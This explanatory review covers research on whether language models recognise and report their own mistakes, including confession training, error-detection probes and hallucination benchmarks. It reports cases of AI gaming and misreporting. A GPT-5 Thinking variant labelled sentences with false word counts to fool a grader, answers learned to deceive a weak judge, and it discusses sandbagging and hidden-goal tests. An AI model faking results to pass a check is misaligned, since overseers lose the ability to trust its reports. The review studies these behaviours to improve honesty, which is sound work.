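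The evidence that training can improve the confidence signal itself comes from methods that reward or teach confidence directly. The selector raised AUROC on unchanged answers by 0.073 on TriviaQA, and CARE improved ranking in mathematics at the same accuracy. Both gains carried over to new questions, but the selector's did not carry over well enough to make answering worthwhile on Natural Questions.

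## Training models to report their own errors

A model rewarded for abstaining gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried a method that does not change the answer. They trained a model to write a second text, called a confession, about whether its answer did what the user had asked, and rewarded the confession only for its honesty.

### How confession training works

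OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores that answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, which is an instruction separate from the user's, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists every explicit or implied instruction its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
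4. A separate reward model scores the confession. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to trick the grader, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

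*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty should earn more than lying in a confession, even though a model can fool the confession judge too. Suppose a genuine solution to a hard coding problem has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The reward for the answer then favors the trick. In the confession, denying the trick might also work half the time, but a model that admits it can point to the exact line where it cheated. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more.

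### Why a confession tests the two explanations

To produce a confession, a model answers a question, is then asked whether its answer was right, and is rewarded for its report. If the model internally represents a date as a guess, the report should reveal that. Otherwise, the report will repeat the mistake.

Of the two hypothetical models introduced at the start, model B would reject its 40 low-confidence answers, most of which are wrong, if admitting errors carried no penalty. Model A would report most accurately by endorsing all 100 of its answers, because it gives each one a 60% chance of being right.

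A yes-or-no report can also miss a model's doubt. A model that is 80% sure of half its answers and 55% sure of the rest would report most accurately by calling every answer correct, even though it has some ability to tell the two groups apart. Asking for a probability would reveal the difference.

### Results by type of failure

OpenAI tested the model on datasets that differed from its training data and were meant to provoke scheming, cheating, broken instructions and hallucinations. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, so the confession rate depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 40% of cases, it confessed in 89% of them, but if it misbehaved in 10%, it confessed in only 56% of them. The average could also hide a poor result on one dataset.

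The clearest results concern tricks like the false word counts. The researchers deliberately used a weak judge that counted badly to grade both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate over the same training, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its failures.

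Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed a specific objective rather than that it was unsure. Full confessions seemed to become rarer on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The researchers read those confessions and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason.

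Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives a separate confession rate for factual hallucinations, so we can't compare it with the near-perfect rate for false word counts. But OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that models are more likely to fail to confess when they were confused than when they misbehaved intentionally. A model that believes an invented birthday is correct hasn't noticed its mistake, so we should expect confessions to miss that kind of error more often than a faked word count.

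### Whether missed hallucinations prove missing self-knowledge

Yona and colleagues go further, saying that this training fails to transfer to hallucinations and taking that failure as evidence of missing self-knowledge. They give no confession rate. OpenAI's explanation also suggests that the training works less well for hallucinations, but OpenAI says the model is "very likely" to confess across a set of tests that included them. OpenAI's accounts therefore don't support the claim that the training fails to transfer at all.

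Even a very low confession rate for hallucinations could have several causes besides missing self-knowledge, including the training itself. Yona and colleagues describe the result as a deficit that persists "under strong supervision", but the confession judge has no answer key. It can check that a sentence has 14 words instead of 12, but it may be unable to verify a stranger's birthday. If so, its reward can't reliably favor admitting a false date over endorsing it. Kang and colleagues found a similar weakness in reward models, which rated unfamiliar claims as true when trained only on true ones.

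Terven and colleagues used an answer key to train their selector to judge finished answers, so confession training might also do better on facts with an answer key. It would probably need factual questions in the training mix too, since probes trained on one kind of task usually transfer poorly to others. OpenAI also used relatively little computation and data, so its experiment is a weak test of what a larger one could achieve.

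Confessions may also be less accurate for hallucinations because factual errors are harder to check. A model can check a word count by recounting the sentence in front of it, but it can check a birthday only against the same memory that produced the wrong date. Even a model with some doubt would miss some of these errors, because in a yes-or-no verdict it should endorse a date it considers 60% likely to be right.

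How confessions are scored could matter too. In the newer analysis, a confession counts as good only if it says that the misbehavior made the answer fail an objective. A model that listed a date under "uncertainties" would have been honest about its doubt but would not have met that standard.

A model may also endorse an answer because the answer is its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models became more confident in an earlier answer when they could see it in the prompt. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that ten judge models all scored text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Six of the ten both raised scores for text labeled as their own and lowered scores for text labeled as the other model's.

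This bias can't be the whole explanation, because it should also make models defend their faked word counts, and they confess to those. It could still determine a model's judgment when the model has little evidence either way. Barak and colleagues point out an opposing effect, which is that a model judging its own answer can draw on the activations that produced it. They haven't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's. That comparison would help show how much of a confession comes from self-knowledge.

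### Asking a model to judge its finished answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a simpler version of the test, without confession training, in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. The model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

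The result falls between the two predictions. The model rejected its wrong answers at about 16 times the rate of its right ones, so it had some usable self-knowledge. But it still endorsed most of its errors when it had nothing obvious to gain by doing so. At its accuracy of 75.5%, discarding the answers it rejected would remove about 78 errors and 15 right answers from every 1,000. That would leave about 167 errors among 907 answers, lowering the error rate from 24.5% to 18.4%.

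Gemma was better at spotting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than its own, and less inclined to approve them. That fits a bias toward its own answers, but another reason is that its own mistakes were the wrong answers most plausible to it, because the researchers had it give its most probable answer every time. Its detection improved further as the supplied answers became less plausible.

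Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer. Among wrong answers, it predicted which ones the model would endorse with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and word probabilities. This shows that the model had largely settled its verdict before anyone asked for one. The probe predicts that verdict rather than whether the answer is right.

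*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the activations just after an answer predicted whether the model would later abstain, but they tracked its readiness to stand by the answer more closely than the answer's correctness. A model that honestly reported this state would describe its commitment accurately and still endorse many false dates. This result favors Yona and colleagues' reading, at least for the Gemma models.

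*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after answering 1,800 questions in each subject area. Confidence stated after answering usually predicted correctness better, but the gains were modest. They were largest in mathematics, probably because a written solution gives the model steps to check.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) also finds that a trained confidence predictor on Qwen3 8B works better after the reply is written than before. Before the reply exists, the predictor has to give every possible reply to a question the same score, so it can't distinguish good replies from bad ones. The early score takes 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the later one takes tens to hundreds of seconds because it has to wait for the reply.

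### Errors a model has the knowledge to catch

A model can also fail to report an error that it has the facts to recognize. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three open models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it elsewhere, for example by naming Hillary Clinton but giving a different birthplace for her when asked separately. They then let the model continue writing after the wrong answer to see whether it would retract it. Depending on the model and question set, the models retracted only 1.5–25.8% of these errors.

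Yang and Jia trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones on other question sets. On the models' own answers, it was better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was right. They conclude that the models' internal state represented most of these wrong answers as true as the models wrote them, even though the contradicting fact was stored elsewhere. Steering supports this account over the possibility that the probe transferred badly. Pushing the activations toward "false" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, and pushing them toward "true" reduced retractions almost to zero.

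They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to say whether each answer was correct. The table shows the results on new questions of the same two kinds.

| Questions | Fine-tuned | Wrong answers retracted | Share of retracted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People matching two conditions | No | 25.8% | 90.1% |
| People matching two conditions | Yes | 84.5% | 78.2% |
| Children of named parents | No | 14.8% | 77.2% |
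| Children of named parents | Yes | 90.3% | 89.9% |

The fine-tuned model caught far more errors. On the first kind of question it also retracted many more right answers, about 24% of them if the test contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The original probe, without retraining, separated right answers from wrong ones better after the model was fine-tuned, so training may have improved the internal signal as well as the wording. Yang and Jia selected errors that the model had the facts to detect, which makes this a favorable case. A confession that checked each condition separately might catch these errors too, but this method doesn't apply to a question about someone's birthday, which has only one condition.

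This evidence limits what can be inferred from missed confessions. A model may not represent an error when it answers but still learn to represent it, if it has the relevant facts and the training labels are accurate. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model to question its own factual answers in stages. The method excludes the stages that contain false answers from the training loss, so the model learns to check those answers without learning to repeat them.

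Learning to admit errors can carry over to other kinds of honesty. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about high-school facts. In half of them, the assistant gave a false answer and then admitted it when asked. The researchers then told the model to keep certain goals secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights. Its admissions identified the conversations with secret goals almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, up from 0 before training.

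This transfer is from factual errors to hidden goals, the reverse of what Yona and colleagues discuss. It doesn't show that a model can report its real hallucinations. GPT-4.1 probably knew the answers to most of the high-school questions, and its instructions stated its hidden goals, so it had the information it needed to confess in both cases.

### Similar training, different honesty

Whether a model admits failure can also depend on chance during training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a number puzzle 20 times, rewarding it for solving the puzzle but not for admitting failure. Across the 20 runs, the models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. In one test, ten runs continued from the same halfway point with different random choices, and the share of failures admitted at the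 end ranged from 11% to 88%.

The models had learned to write a paragraph break before admitting a failure, and inserting that break for them made them admit failure more often. Telling them that a checker had found the attempt wrong didn't make their reporting more consistent. So some failures went unreported because the models never started a report. Confession training avoids this problem by always requesting one. Feng and colleagues caution that their tests can't show whether a model that reported nothing had recognized its error.

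Penalizing the model, on failed attempts, for moving away from its starting behavior cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089, though the model also solved fewer puzzles. Other model families, including Gemma and Phi, didn't show such a large spread. OpenAI rewards confessions directly, which should make them more consistent than the unrewarded admissions in this study, but its accounts don't compare repeated runs of the same training.

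## How recent models behave on hard factual questions

Outside researchers can't see how developers train commercial models, so most evidence about those models comes from test scores. The fullest public record of scores on a test that penalizes errors comes from AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its results can help show whether the models that hallucinate least know their limits better or only answer less often.

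### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test. An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from official documents and other authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each question has one short, exact answer, and the designers kept questions that were hard for models from many developers. Models answer without search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This is close to the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so each model must judge how confident it needs to be to answer.

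Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The main score is:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that abstained on every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested for the paper.

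The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. The paper and the benchmark's current page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, define it in the same way:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model gets wrong or declines, so it leaves out the questions the model gets right. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate rises to 33%.

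News coverage can make hallucination rates sound worse than they are. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) calls GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate "shockingly high", but that rate covers only the 43% of questions that OpenAI's model didn't answer correctly. It answered 57% of all questions correctly and about 37% wrongly, so about 39% of the answers it gave were wrong.

### Right, wrong and declined on version 1

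The same arithmetic works for other models. Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. If only the index and the hallucination rate are known, with both written as fractions, the accuracy is:

accuracy = (index + hallucination rate) ÷ (1 + hallucination rate)

The table applies this to nine models, using figures from the paper, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in April 2026 and from later copies of that page. Words in brackets are reasoning settings. The published figures don't separate partial answers from abstentions, so the table combines them and excludes partial answers from attempted accuracy. Rounding can shift the calculated shares by about a percentage point.

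| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Attempted accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 71% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% | 86% |
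| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 50–65% | 6–21% | 14–43% | 76–89% | 13–60% |

GPT-6 Astra led the index on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026 with a score of 44, but it was not in the top three for either accuracy or low hallucination rate. Its accuracy was therefore at most 65%, the third-highest listed, and its hallucination rate was at least 13%, the third-lowest listed.

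Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest known rate in the table, and Jackson and colleagues class it among the more reliable models. But only 42% of its attempts were right, slightly fewer than GPT-5's 44%. Haiku made fewer false statements than GPT-5 because it answered far fewer questions. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the September page, 1%, but ranked far from the top for accuracy.

OpenAI's models improved in a different way. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 18 points, the share answered wrongly fell by 12, and the share declined or partly answered halved. GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers because it knew more, not because it declined more often. But its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, rose from 81% to 86%.

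Added knowledge seems mainly to have led Anthropic's models to answer more questions. From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 21 points and the share declined fell from 35% to 9%, but the share answered incorrectly rose slightly. Accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 70% to 74%.

Google's Gemini models are the clearest case of errors falling with almost no loss of correct answers. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro launched with an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's 39%, which implies about 53% right and 40% wrong. On Artificial Analysis's March 2026 page, its accuracy was 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 55%. The newer model gave only 22% wrong answers, about 18 points fewer than Gemini 3 Pro at launch.

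The incentive explanation predicts this result if the model already had a good signal of whether its answers were right and began to act on it. The same result would follow if the model had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If it had only become stricter about when to answer, it should have lost more right answers, although newly learned facts could have replaced the ones it withheld.

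### Version 1.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models scored lower on the new version, but Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

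As of early November 2026, the page ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with an overall score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. An earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon does have the highest overall score, but its hallucination rate is higher than Argon's.

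| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 54–66% | 6–18% | 16–39% | 79–90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

Argon didn't make the top three, so it scored at most 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, it answered no more than about 49% of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered about half or more. Carbon's share of right answers was at least 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, while its share of wrong answers was only 1 to 3 points higher. Argon therefore had the lowest hallucination rate among leading systems but was not the most useful of them.

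Carbon answered 5% of the questions wrongly and Fable 5.1 answered 22% wrongly, partly because Carbon attempted only about 63% of them and Fable attempted 90%. If Fable had declined questions at random until it answered as few as Carbon, its wrong answers would have fallen to about 15% of all questions. Answering less often therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the difference. The rest must come from Carbon knowing more of the answers it gave or choosing better which questions to answer.

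### The empty corner

Yona and colleagues found no model on SimpleQA Verified with both high overall accuracy and high accuracy on the questions it attempts, and there is none on AA-Omniscience either. Carbon is close to the top for accuracy on attempted questions, but its overall accuracy is 59%. Fable is more accurate overall but gets about a quarter of its attempts wrong.

As in the earlier plot, the empty corner is weak evidence about self-knowledge. The number of right answers Carbon gave up to make so few errors is more informative. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the published range, lost 28% of its right answers when it cut its errors from 25% to 5% of all questions.

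Carbon's error rate is also about 5%. If it had given up 28% of its right answers by abstaining, it would have got about 81% of the questions right by answering them all, 13 points more than any model on the leaderboard. If it would instead have matched Fable's 68% by answering everything, it gave up about 14% of its right answers, and its AUROC was at least about 0.86. If it would have got 75% right, the minimum AUROC falls to 0.80, which is within the published range.

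This weakens the conjecture that models can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to avoid most errors without losing many right answers. At least one model, Carbon, now seems to avoid errors while losing fewer right answers than the simulation allows, unless it knows far more than its rivals. Its loss still isn't small, which in the simulation required an AUROC of at least 0.95. We also can't properly calculate how well Carbon tells right answers from wrong ones without its answers to the questions it declined.

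It may also be easier for a model to tell which questions it can answer on this test than among users' questions. The test has 42 topics, so a model could learn that it usually fails on some of them and decline those questions, without detecting whether it knows the particular fact.

### Separating the causes

More stored knowledge is the best-supported cause of the general decline in errors. The highest accuracy rose from 39% in the paper in November 2025 to 67% on the same version of the test by September 2026. These models had no search tools, so the gain must come from what they had learned or from reasoning better about it. More reasoning doesn't seem to add much by itself, since GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its high setting and 43 at the more intensive one.

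How confident a model must be before it answers seems to depend more on its developer than on its general ability. When the index launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did better on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is stronger on general tests. We wouldn't expect either pattern if more capable models were automatically more cautious.

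Better discrimination is the most plausible explanation for part of the gap between Carbon and Fable, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish this. Kalai and colleagues told o4-mini and GPT-5-mini to guess on every SimpleQA question. To find out how many of Carbon's withheld answers were right, researchers could give it the same instruction. They could then compare models at equal coverage, as in the tests of reinforcement learning.

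Developers may also be training for tests of this kind. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a ranking that developers have reason to care about. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) weighted accuracy on the test at 8% of the index and the absence of hallucinations at 4%. The weights are now 10% and 5%. Kalai and colleagues want well-known leaderboards to penalize errors, and this is a modest version of that change.

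The headline ranking uses the hallucination rate, though, which can create odd incentives. For example, if Fable 5.1 replaced 1% of its answers, all of them right, with abstentions, its hallucination rate would fall from 69% to 67%. It would lose 0.10 points in the ranking for lower accuracy and gain about 0.10 for its lower hallucination rate, so giving another right answer instead of abstaining would barely raise the score of a model in that position.

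Training for the test could give a model real self-knowledge, or only a habit of caution that depends on instructions, like the test's, that invite it to abstain. Google says Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Argon, but its statements, as reported by Tom's Hardware, don't cover the rewards that led to this behavior. Running the questions with and without the invitation to abstain would help distinguish self-knowledge from habit.

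Memorization is a less likely explanation. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991. That comparison was made at the version's launch, when the public questions had just replaced the old ones. It shows that the public set is representative, and a later gap between the two scores would suggest memorization.

### Questions a model shouldn't be able to answer

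AA-Omniscience mixes facts a model has learned with facts it hasn't, so nobody knows which questions a given model ought to decline. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, instead tried to use only questions beyond each model's knowledge. Their 3,000 questions fall into four equal groups:

- Questions about invented people, places or things.
- Questions about events after the model's training data ends.
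- Questions about true but extremely obscure facts.
- Questions about a value that is missing from an accompanying document.

They sorted replies into abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged right answers and unhedged wrong ones, then calculated two scores:

restraint = share of replies that abstain or hedge

avoidance of false claims = 1 − share of replies that are unhedged and wrong

If a model abstains on 600 of 1,000 questions, hedges on 100, and answers the rest without hedging, getting 50 right and 250 wrong, it scores 0.70 for restraint and 0.75 for avoiding false claims. The second score is always higher by the share of questions the model answers correctly without hedging, so the two scores largely measure the same behavior. A third score compares the model's stated confidence, which the researchers asked for separately, with how often its unhedged answers were right.

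This scoring gives credit for hedging, unlike the three-way scoring used by Kalai and colleagues. It is therefore closer to the faithful uncertainty that Yona and colleagues favor, although it doesn't measure whether a hedge matches the model's internal confidence.

The 14 models in the main analysis had combined scores from 0.31 to 0.81. Nearly all scored almost perfectly on a separate test of finding information that a document did contain, so reading ability can't explain the spread. Şenol and colleagues also found that models with more restraint were not reliably better calibrated. If restraint came mainly from a good sense of what the model knew, we might expect more restrained models to be better calibrated. The lack of a reliable link suggests that restraint is partly a trained policy, which fits the incentive explanation. This evidence is weak, because 14 models are too few to rule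 out a relationship and calibration is not the same as discrimination.

The study can't show that a restrained model knows its limits. A model that declined every question would get full marks for both restraint and avoiding false claims. A model could also score well by recognizing features of the question, such as a recent date or a gap in the document. Only the questions about obscure facts clearly require a model to judge its own memory. Some models may know a few of those facts, and a correct, unhedged answer then lowers their restraint score.

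The researchers also excluded replies that used hidden reasoning, so the results don't cover the settings in which leading models scored best on AA-Omniscience. Adding an equal number of obscure questions that each model had already answered correctly would show whether a model was declining every question.
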